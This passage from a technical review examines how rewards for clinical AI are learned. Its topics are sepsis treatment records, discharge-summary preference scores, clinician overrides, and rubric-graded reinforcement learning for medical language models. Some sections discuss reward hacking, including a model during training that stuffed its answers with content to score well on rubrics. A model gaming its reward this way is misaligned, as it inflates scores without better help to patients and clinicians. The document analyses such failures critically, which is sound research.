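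On 9,404 stays from the same Boston hospital, the learned reward rose once mean blood pressure passed 65, fell above 100, and dropped when lactate exceeded 2. These thresholds match those in a reward that clinicians wrote by hand for an earlier study. A linear version matched the doctors' actions about as often as the curved one (74.8% against 74.7%), but it rewarded higher lactate and deeper coma, and its policy gave fluids but never vasopressors. The curved version also had faults, including a high reward for a systolic pressure of around 200.

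The matching figures are weak evidence about either reward, because much of the match comes from a training step that keeps the policy close to one that imitates the clinicians. When Chang and colleagues removed that step, the match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Agreement with guidelines is also weaker support than it looks, because if doctors have learned to keep blood pressure above 65, a good method will recover that number from their records whether or not it is the best target for patients.

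### Were the recorded decisions good ones?

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) lists two other assumptions that come with assuming clinicians' decisions were near-optimal: the decisions follow one coherent reward, and the records cover enough of them. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the "clinician policy" in their data is a mixture of decisions by many people.

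One response is to remove doubtful decisions. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* fits a reward, discards patient records in which treatment differed greatly from what peers did, and fits the reward again. The benefit varied by disease and demographic group. Peer consensus is also an imperfect guide to quality, because filtering by it keeps mistakes that all clinicians make and removes good decisions that peers had not yet adopted.

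Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, ranks records by quality instead of discarding poor ones. Adding poor records without ranking them made the learned policy worse. Islam also lets the reward change during a case, which improved predictions on three hospital datasets and one from a tutoring system. This fits clinical practice, where a doctor resuscitating a patient in the first hour has different priorities from one weaning the same patient off drugs two days later. But ranking records requires choosing a measure of good results, and much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning was avoiding that choice.

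Some decisions look like mistakes only because the records are incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors treat everyone correctly, but the database omits blood pressure, so they appear to choose B three times in four for identical patients. Under the exponential model, the algorithm infers that B's reward exceeds A's by ln 3, or about 1.10, for every patient. A policy that maximises this reward gives B to everyone, including the quarter who need A.

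The method estimates how much information could be missing. It fits one shared reward, freezes it, and then finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look optimal. On intensive care records of low blood pressure, the shared reward matched 63% of decisions and the adjusted one 89%. This increase is unsurprising because the method fits the adjustments to those same decisions. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It averaged 13.66 when the algorithm had only the time, 13.56 when it also had a few measurements of little relevance, and 5.63 when it had everything in the database. The remaining 5.63 could reflect what doctors noticed at the bedside or their errors. The method cannot separate the two because it assumes the doctors' decisions were good.

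Another problem is that habit and local protocol can leave too little variation in treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tried to predict how sepsis patients' condition would change, and found that knowing the clinicians' treatment decisions did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that treatment may vary too little for its effects to show. If a unit's protocol gives the same dose to every patient of a certain kind, the inferred reward will favour that dose, even though the records contain no evidence about the alternatives. The hypotension studies by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, Chang and colleagues, and Benac and colleagues all use records from Beth Israel Deaconess, so its protocols could have shaped all three rewards.

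### Learning from discharge summaries

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that combining different kinds of evidence can remove some of the ambiguity about a reward. Clinical notes are a natural candidate because they describe both what the doctors did and how well the patient's stay went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan and colleagues turn discharge summaries into a reward for treatment with fluids and vasopressors, using a method they call clinical narrative-informed preference rewards (CN-PR).

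The dataset covered 25,370 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess, in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each stay from 1 to 5 based on the patient's discharge summary.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
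| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The language model also gave each summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. One patient came off norepinephrine quickly, received two heart stents and went home. His stay got a score of 4 and a relevance rating of 0.82.

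Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay of each pair a higher total reward. The network assigns a reward to each four-hour step from the patient's measurements and the doses given, and R is the sum over the stay. For a pair in which stay i scored higher than stay j, the loss is

w · log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

with w = Δ · ηᵢ · ηⱼ and m = m₀ + αΔ

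Here Δ is the difference between the two scores, and ηᵢ and ηⱼ are the relevance ratings. The constants m₀ and α set the margin m, the amount by which the better stay's score should exceed the other's. A further term keeps the individual rewards small. Without the weight and the margin, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, three times the weight of a pair scoring 5 and 4 with the same ratings. If the margin is 3 and the better stay already leads by 3 points, the logarithm is 0.69, compared with 0.05 without a margin, so training continues to push the two stays apart.

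The formula treats the scores as evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3, between dying and surviving with severe damage, counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, between partial and good recovery. Few clinicians would weight the two steps equally if asked directly. CN-PR avoids hand-picked weights for blood pressure or lactate, but the wording and spacing of the five categories influence the reward in a similar way.

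Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, independently scored 150 of the summaries. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They used a version that treats a disagreement of two categories as four times as serious as a disagreement of one.

| Rating | Comparison | Weighted kappa | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
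| Quality of stay | Clinician with clinician | 0.917 | 73.6% |
| Quality of stay | Language model with clinician | 0.910 | 72.2% |
| Relevance | Clinician with clinician | 0.684 | 51.8% |
| Relevance | Language model with clinician | 0.661 | 48.7% |

The language model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The kappa of 0.91 overstates how easy it is to agree on a score, because any reader can see whether the patient died, which alone separates scores 1 and 2 from the rest. Even with written definitions, two clinicians gave different scores to about a quarter of the stays.

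### Did the learned reward lead to better treatment?

Tan and colleagues trained policies on several rewards with the same offline algorithm. They then measured how far each patient's actual doses were from each policy's recommendations. They used regression to relate that distance to the outcome, adjusting for age, other illnesses and initial severity. They repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, using a version of the CN-PR reward learned in Boston but training new policies on the Dutch data. The table shows the change in each outcome when a patient's treatment was one standard deviation further from the policy.

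| Outcome | Hospital | CN-PR | Survival-only reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without organ support, first week | Boston | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| | Amsterdam | −0.59 | −0.52 | +0.04 |
| Hours until shock resolved | Boston | +7.79 | +5.12 | −4.17 |
| | Amsterdam | +5.64 | +4.44 | −3.27 |
| Odds of death in hospital, multiplied by | Boston | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| | Amsterdam | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.27 |

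CN-PR and the survival-only reward were about equal for mortality. In Boston, CN-PR was more strongly linked to organ support and shock than the survival-only reward was. In Amsterdam, the differences were in the same direction, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

The random policy's results suggest that these links are poor evidence of better treatment. It picks doses regardless of the patient's condition, yet in Boston, treatment further from its advice was associated with shock ending 4.17 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 3.50 to 4.84). This is probably because random advice averages out to middling doses, so the patients whose treatment differed most from it include many who received almost no treatment because they were less ill. The adjustment for severity evidently did not remove this effect.

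The same effect could favour CN-PR, whose policy recommends little treatment for milder cases. Among these, a patient who received heavy doses was treated very differently from what the policy recommends, and was probably sicker in ways that the regression missed. The outcome definitions add to the problem because they count anyone receiving a vasopressor as being in shock and needing organ support, so heavier use of the drug automatically worsens both outcomes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results show associations, not causes.

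Off-policy evaluation would not settle the question either, because it uses the same records and would have to score every policy with one chosen reward.

### Knowing how the story ended

The writer of a discharge summary already knows the outcome, and in CN-PR this affects the score by design. If two similar patients receive identical treatment and one dies, the survivor scores at least 3 and the other at most 2. These scores are reasonable descriptions of how each patient fared, but using them in training to decide which doses were good introduces outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result.

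With thousands of patients, luck should largely average out, but other distortions would not. The score covers the whole hospital stay, but the reward applies it to at most 72 hours of treatment, so a complication in the second week counts against doses given in the first few days. Doctors may also describe a treatment more favourably when the patient recovered. The check by three clinicians could not detect this because they read the same summaries, including the outcomes. A better test would have clinicians score the treatment with the outcome removed, or use notes written during the stay. Tan and colleagues suggest using such notes in future work to learn rewards that change over time.

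### Asking fewer, better questions

Clinicians can also compare courses of treatment directly, but their time is expensive. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the comparisons so that fewer are needed. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns from past records how patients respond to treatment, then repeats these steps:

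1. Fit several reward models to the answers collected so far. They agree on most of those answers but differ elsewhere.
2. Find the best policy under each reward model, avoiding treatments whose effects the records leave uncertain.
3. Simulate patients under these policies, and pick the two courses whose ranking the reward models disagree about most.
4. Ask the expert which course is better, and add the answer to the data.

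A simpler approach, uncertainty sampling, picks the two treatment courses from real patient records whose ranking is most uncertain. It can waste questions comparing two bad courses that no sensible policy would produce. Sim-OPRL limits its questions to courses that the best policy might produce.

Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL and uncertainty sampling in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 possible patient states and three treatments that can each be on or off. Sim-OPRL needed 225 ± 46 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale, while uncertainty sampling needed 642 ± 72. A method that could try treatments directly on the simulated patients needed only 75, which shows how much the number of comparisons depends on having an accurate model of how patients respond. At two minutes per comparison, Sim-OPRL would cut the expert's work from about 21 hours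 to seven and a half.

However, the answers to these questions came from the simulator's own reward, not from clinicians. That reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Clinicians would also weigh side effects and recovery, and would sometimes disagree, so they would probably need to answer more questions. They would also have to judge invented patients, and if the courses they compared were as unrealistic as some of the AI Clinician's simulations, their preferences would teach the system very little.

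## Learning from the recommendations clinicians reject

When a system recommends treatment A and the clinician orders B instead, a designer can count the override as a vote for B in the Bradley–Terry formula. Such votes have some advantages over judgements about simulated patients, because the clinician knows the patient, is responsible for the choice and can pick an option the system never considered.

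Clinicians may reject a recommendation without thinking it is wrong, like the nurse practitioner who had never started a patient on the heart-failure drug. Others may be too busy to read the recommendation, or may want to wait for a blood test. Unless someone records the reason, every rejection looks the same in the log.

### What a rejection can mean

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from pop-up warnings about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%, even though reviewers within a study usually agreed closely. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts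 and in each study's criteria, so a high override rate could mean bad alerts or bad decisions.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. Rejecting an irrelevant alert is evidence about the rule that triggered it, but hardly any about the treatment. Doctors also override alerts they should have followed. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides in primary care inappropriate, many because the drug combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure.

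Asking clinicians for a reason helps less than one might hope. In that study the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", but monitoring followed in only 35.5% of the cases checked. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about managing high blood pressure in kidney disease, which is closer to treatment advice. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They had postponed the decision, so these overrides don't show a preference for another treatment. Only 11 overrides were for a different dose.

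### Four responses to advice about sepsis

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients from past records, with advice from the AI Clinician for three of the patients. The researchers chose cases where its advice differed from what clinicians had usually done, and saw four patterns of behaviour among the participants.

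| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or set it aside |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

A log with only "accept" and "reject" options would misrepresent many of the decisions in the largest group. One doctor had no real objection to a small dose of norepinephrine but would have given fluids first and added the drug within a couple of hours if they failed. The log would record this only as a rejection. Other objections concerned how the designers had divided up the doses. The third of the five fluid levels, for example, was 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Eleven participants wanted a bedside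 assessment, such as an ultrasound scan, whose results the system would not receive.

Acceptances are no easier to interpret. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 25 physicians, found that when doctors agreed with advice, it usually confirmed a plan they already had, and that they rarely adopted advice that contradicted their first assessment. Clinicians can also follow bad advice, perhaps sometimes because overruling a computer carries legal risk. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses. Clinicians appeared to follow 25 of these completely and 42 in part.

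*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how many rejected recommendations might be acceptable. In a simulated ward where a third of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe, 38 physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If a real system gave unsafe advice one time in 20 and doctors behaved the same way, about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. "Safe" here only means that the dose was not extreme, so some of the doctors may still have had a better plan.

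### Sorting overrides by cause

The framework that Singh and colleagues published in April 2026 is designed to infer why a clinician overrode a recommendation. It sorts overrides into five types, so that different causes can change different parts of the system. If the clinician has information that the system lacks, the override points to a gap in the patient data. If the clinician has the same information but judges it differently, the override gets full weight in training the reward model. An override caused by a practical obstacle gets no weight. If the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, the override gets less weight in the reward model and full weight in a second model, which estimates the clinician's capability.

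Payment and organisational habit matter too. A primary care doctor may refer every heart-failure patient to a cardiologist because the practice has never set up a way to start the drugs itself. The framework allows for this by making the reward depend on the payment arrangement as well as on the patient. In Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a clinician prefers treatment B to the recommended A is

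P(B preferred to A | s, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(s, B, c) − R(s, A, c))))

where s is the patient's state, c is the payment context and R is the reward. Capability comes in as a weight on each clinician's responses during training:

weight = b₀ + b₁ × capability

The constant b₀ gives every clinician some influence, and b₁ sets how much extra a capable one gets. Training alternates between the two models:

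1. Hold the reward model fixed, and estimate each clinician's capability in each area of medicine from how well the reward model predicts their responses.
2. Hold the capability estimates fixed, and refit the reward model with the new weights.
3. Repeat.

Singh and colleagues regard a modified recommendation as more informative than a rejected one. If the system recommends 10 mg and the clinician gives 5 mg, the change suggests that the drug was right and the dose too high. Recording these changes suits the clinicians who negotiated in the sepsis study better than a yes-or-no log would, although a decision to give the same drug two hours later would need its own entry.

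### Suppression bias in numbers

The main error the framework is meant to prevent is suppression bias, in which a system stops making a correct but difficult recommendation because most clinicians are not equipped to follow it. Suppose a system correctly recommends that primary care clinicians start a heart-failure drug themselves, but 35 of 50 clinicians reject the advice and refer the patient to a cardiologist. If every response counts equally, the reward gap between starting the drug and referring is ln(15/35), or about −0.85, so the system learns to recommend referral.

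Now suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 of the 50 are practised in starting the drug and that 9 of them accept the advice. Their responses alone give a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20, in favour of the drug. Among the other 40, 6 accept and 34 reject. If a practised clinician's response counts w times as much as anyone else's, the gap is

ln((9w + 6) / (w + 34))

| Weight of a practised clinician (w) | Reward gap | Recommendation |
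|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | Refer |
| 2 | −0.41 | Refer |
| 3.5 | 0 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.78 | Start the drug |
| Only practised clinicians count | 2.20 | Start the drug |

So the correction works only if w is above 3.5, which the proposed weighting formula can barely exceed. Singh and colleagues use a capability of about 0.2 for the clinicians who struggle. If the practised clinicians score 0.8, w can approach 4 but never reach it, and it passes 3.5 only when b₁ is more than 25 times b₀. Even then, the reward gap stays below 0.10. In the paper's own example, where every low-capability clinician rejects the advice and every high-capability one accepts it, the same scores require b₁ to be only more than four times b₀. Whoever sets these two constants may therefore decide which treatment the system recommends.

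### When "capable" comes to mean "agrees with the system"

The calculation above assumed that the practised clinicians were right. In the framework, the system has to judge who is capable by checking whose responses the reward model predicts well. If training starts with equal weights, the first fit gives a gap of −0.85, which predicts a rejection with 70% probability. That prediction fits the 35 who rejected the advice better than the 15 who accepted it, so the next step rates the 35 as more capable, and the next fit moves further in the wrong direction.

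The same clinicians' decisions about other treatments might correct this. Singh and colleagues also start the capability estimates from credentials, experience and specialty. But if the result depends on those starting values, the credentials are determining what the overrides were supposed to determine.

A simpler model shows why more comparisons may not help. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a competence score for each rater, from −1 for someone who systematically picks the worse option to 1 for a reliable rater. Since only the product affects the predictions, doubling every reward and halving every competence score leaves them unchanged. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale with extra constraints. The predictions also stay the same if every reward and every competence score changes sign,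 which swaps good treatments with bad ones and reliable raters with those who systematically pick the worse option. Choosing between the two versions requires information from outside the comparisons. Suppression bias arises where most clinicians are not competent, so assuming that most raters are competent would not solve the problem there.

The language-model training method in *RE-PO* (2025) gives lower reliability scores to raters whose labels consistently disagree with the model's evolving preferences. It treats these raters as noisy, but a careful rater with a well-founded minority view could also score low. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one form of alternating training converges, and adds confidence bounds for the reward. Its tests used simulations and language-model data, so they don't show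 whether clinical overrides meet its assumptions.

A clinician's experience, an obvious outside measure of capability, does not predict acceptance in any simple way. Singh and colleagues imagine experienced internists overriding the heart-failure advice 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80% of the time. They take the 15% as a sign that the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. In the 2023 sepsis study, behaviour did not follow seniority, and both clinicians who always relied on the advice were senior physicians. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior doctors in how often they stopped unsafe advice, though juniors asked for a second opinion far more often.

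In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the system's answer 66% of the time when it disagreed with their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48. This is some support for giving experts' feedback more weight, but training on the professors' rejections would still have taught the system more errors than corrections. Researchers could count those errors because the ear images had known diagnoses, whereas a decision to give fluids in sepsis has no known correct answer.

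Inferring the type of each override brings back the same circularity. If most highly rated clinicians accept a recommendation that one colleague rejects, the framework treats the rejection as more likely to reflect a lack of capability. A doctor could therefore lose influence for spotting a problem the others missed. The classifier also depends on the reward and capability models while helping to train both, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the three will converge.

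Singh and colleagues' main safeguard is to check the finished reward model against patient outcomes. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they discard it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. They acknowledge that this check requires careful causal analysis, since doctors may refer sicker patients. Outcomes are also of little help once the system has stopped making a recommendation, because clinicians can no longer accept it and show that it works. They therefore suggest occasionally reintroducing recommendations that the model scores poorly, and checking the recommendations it has dropped against guidelines.

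### Payment inside the reward

Singh and colleagues argue that clinicians' habits reflect how their organisations earn money. Under fee-for-service, which pays for each visit or procedure, a practice has little reason to learn to start a drug that it could leave to a specialist. Singh and colleagues prefer contracts that pay for results, and consider ACCESS the clearest current example. ACCESS is a ten-year pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes technology-supported care for long-term conditions such as diabetes, pain and depression.

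Knowing the contract could help explain an override, but Singh and colleagues also include it in the reward, which they describe as the "clinical-economic value" of an action. The same treatment for the same patient can therefore score differently under different contracts. They also write that the model's task is to learn which action is clinically correct for the patient's condition. If that is the aim, designers should use the contract only in the part of the model that predicts clinicians' behaviour, and remove its influence before the system ranks treatments. Otherwise a recommendation may partly reflect what pays the employer.

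Paying for results does not remove this problem. Singh and colleagues describe ACCESS as basing payment on whether a patient reaches a set threshold, such as one for blood sugar or blood pressure, within a year. If a patient's very high blood sugar improves a great deal but misses the target, the patient has benefited, but that result brings in no payment. A reward that included this incentive would favour patients already close to the threshold.

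The capability score has a similar weakness. Half of it measures whether a clinician can carry out a treatment safely, and the other half whether their usual practice aims at patient outcomes rather than at what makes financial sense under fee-for-service. Clinicians who knew that supervisors would see these estimates on a dashboard would have a reason to accept recommendations they doubted, and the system would then count those acceptances as evidence that its recommendations were right.

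The framework grew out of a commercial deployment. STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care* (2025) reports that the company behind it, Altitude, raised $5.4 million for technology to improve nurse practitioners' skills. Singh and colleagues acknowledge drawing on a single platform. Their paper describes a design but does not test whether it recovers better recommendations than equal weighting, and no later results seem to have appeared.

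They estimate that a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, or 80 to 120 per working day. They warn that even ten seconds of extra input for each would be intolerable, so clinicians would have to give most reasons in a click or two. Doctors working in similar conditions clicked "will monitor as recommended" and then usually did not monitor. A sensible first test would be to have independent clinicians explain a sample of overrides using the patients' charts, without seeing the capability scores, and then compare their explanations with the system's.

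## Comparisons and rubrics for training medical language models

Developers of medical language models ask clinicians what makes an answer good more often than they infer it from overrides. Zhongjing, a Chinese model from 2023, was one of the first medical models to go through every stage of RLHF. Its developers trained it on medical text, fine-tuned it on data that included about 70,000 real doctor-patient conversations, and then trained it further using rankings of its answers by people with medical training.

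Rankings like these are expensive because someone qualified has to read every answer. They also record which answer was better but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reasons from many examples.

### Grades from leading specialists

Giuffrè, You and colleagues (2025), in *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models*, spent a great deal of expert time on one condition, bleeding from the upper digestive tract. They asked five senior clinical guideline authors to answer 13 questions in writing, such as at what haemoglobin level to give a transfusion. They then ranked 27 language model configurations by how closely their answers resembled the specialists'. With the best of three similarity measures, this ranking was close to a ranking by accuracy (correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 on three sets of questions).

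To train EVAL's reward model, four medical experts graded 8,580 answers to 13 questions as accurate or not. If each expert read every answer and spent one minute on it, the grading would have taken 572 hours in total. EVAL then used the reward model to score five new answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method known as rejection sampling. This does not change the language model, so EVAL is not reinforcement learning, although its reward model could supply the reward for it.

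The table shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-4o with and without this selection. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words.

| Temperature | One answer | Best-scoring of five |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 65.0% | 79.6% |
| Above 1.6 | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| All settings | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Giuffrè and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.36%, but the figures in the last row give 13%, or about 7 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from temperatures that no hospital would have reason to use, and at ordinary settings it is only one percentage point. Easy cases also inflate the reward model's agreement with human graders, which was 87.9% overall on answers from GPT-4 with access to the guidelines. Above a temperature of 1.6, agreement was 99.2% because almost every answer was obviously bad. Below 1.2, the reward model identified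 only 67% of the inaccurate answers. A second test used a different model's answers to the same 13 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward model might not work as well on other clinical questions.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics save expert time because a physician writes the criteria for a question once, and a second language model, the grader, can then use them to score thousands of trial answers. The physician gives each criterion a number of points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the reward.

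Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain spreading to their left arm for half an hour. A physician might write three criteria:

- Tells the person to call an ambulance now: +10
- Explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack: +5
- Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes: −8

Researchers scale the total in more than one way. The standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it, divides the points by the highest possible score, here 15, and raises any negative result to zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a formula that also gives credit for avoiding a negative item. An answer that doesn't suggest waiting gets 8 points, and the formula divides the total by 23 instead of 15.

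| Answer | Points | Standard reward | Reward with credit for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, no explanation | 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Ambulance and explanation, but also suggests waiting | 7 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Explanation, and suggests waiting | −3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Each of the better answers gets the same reward under both formulas. But the standard formula gives the dangerous third answer the same reward as a blank one, so it doesn't train a model to give no answer rather than bad advice.

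Developers usually train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the model wrote the four answers in the table, the average standard reward would be 0.28. The dangerous answer and the blank one would both fall 0.28 below it, so training would discourage them equally. With credit for avoidance, the average would be 0.5, and training would discourage the dangerous answer more, because it would fall 0.28 below the average and the blank one only 0.15 below.

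### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, did much to make this format standard for testing medical language models. According to *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but consensus criteria, which several doctors agreed on, apply to many. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health, and the criteria cover five aspects of quality, including completeness and communication. A language model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original set-up, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

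The 1,000 hardest questions form a separate test, HealthBench Hard. In one, an obstetrics trainee asks whether to raise insulin from 16 units to 20 for a patient with diabetes who is 32 weeks pregnant. A good answer has to address both the dose and the risk of low blood sugar.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and uses real conversations between clinicians and language models. Its rubrics are far shorter, with an average of 2.16 criteria per question against 11.45 for HealthBench, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026).

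### Baichuan-M2: three kinds of reward

Physicians cannot write a new rubric for every question in a large training set. Dou and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan therefore trained a language model to write rubrics. Medical experts first defined what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy or empathy. Language models drafted criteria, and the experts picked those that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10. The rubric generator learned from these examples.

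On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria were consistent with the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1 judged the consistency, and it counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same dimension. Two criteria can both concern the safety of a treatment and still call for different treatments, so the 92.7% mainly measures agreement about topics.

Baichuan-M2 itself, a model with 32 billion parameters, went through three stages of reinforcement learning:

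1. **Rules.** The model answered questions with a single correct answer, including mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis, and a program checked the result. This improved medical reasoning more than medical knowledge.
2. **Rubrics.** The model answered open questions about consultations, treatment plans and medicines. The generator wrote a rubric for each question and a language model graded the answers.
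3. **Conversations.** The model questioned a simulated patient based on a real medical record. After each exchange, the generator wrote criteria for that point in the conversation, and the grader scored the model's next reply.

The second stage needed two corrections. When the grader checked a negative criterion, it often judged whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether the unwanted behaviour was present. The developers fixed this by giving it different instructions for positive and negative items. The model also began to include everything it could in its answers, so the developers added a bonus of 4/√L to the reward, where L is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting an answer from 1,600 tokens to 400 raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2, which adds as much to the reward as a tenth of the rubric. The bonus applies only when about four-fifths of the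 answers to a question exceed a quality threshold, and answers in the bottom fifth never get it.

They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it held back the growth of the reward. That penalty helps protect against reward hacking, so without it the training depended more on the quality of the rubrics and the grader.

Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, when only GPT-5 had scored higher, with 46.2. The test is not fully independent of the training, because it closely resembles the reward: both use weighted lists of criteria and a language model as grader. Medical experts provided a stronger check by comparing the model's answers on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals with those of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. They preferred Baichuan-M2 in 67% of evaluations for communication, 43% for diagnosis, 37% for treatment and 34% for safety.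 It led on every measure, but its lead was smallest where mistakes would matter most. All three stages contributed to these results, so the results don't show how much the physicians' criteria added.

### The infertility study

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, asked whether a higher reward leads to answers that specialists prefer. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. Each model received a patient's measurements and history and had to produce written reasoning and five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the assisted reproduction technique, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting dose.

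The baseline learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The decisions in those examples came from the records, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. The researchers then trained this model further with GRPO, using the reward

0.3 × technique + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × infertility type + 0.2 × dose

Each of the first three terms is 1 if the model's decision matches the record and 0 otherwise. The dose gets full credit if it is within 25 units of the recorded dose and half credit if it is within 50. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a correct plan scores the same even if the argument for it is unsound.

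A program compared the models' decisions with the records of 821 other patients. Two specialists, both co-authors of the paper, reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Measure | Supervised baseline | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Technique correct | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Regimen correct | 63.70% | 62.36% |
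| Average of these three | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Average dose error | 43.88 units | 44.94 units |
| Reasoning, scored 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of treatment, scored 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with unsupported content | 18.5% | 15% |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The reinforcement-trained model had the highest average accuracy of the four approaches tested, but the specialists chose the baseline about twice as often. Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. The lead in accuracy amounts to only 11 more correct decisions out of 2,463. The improvement in choosing a technique was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.118), and performance fell slightly on two of the four rewarded decisions. The overall gain is so small that the specialists' preference for the baseline hardly contradicts it.

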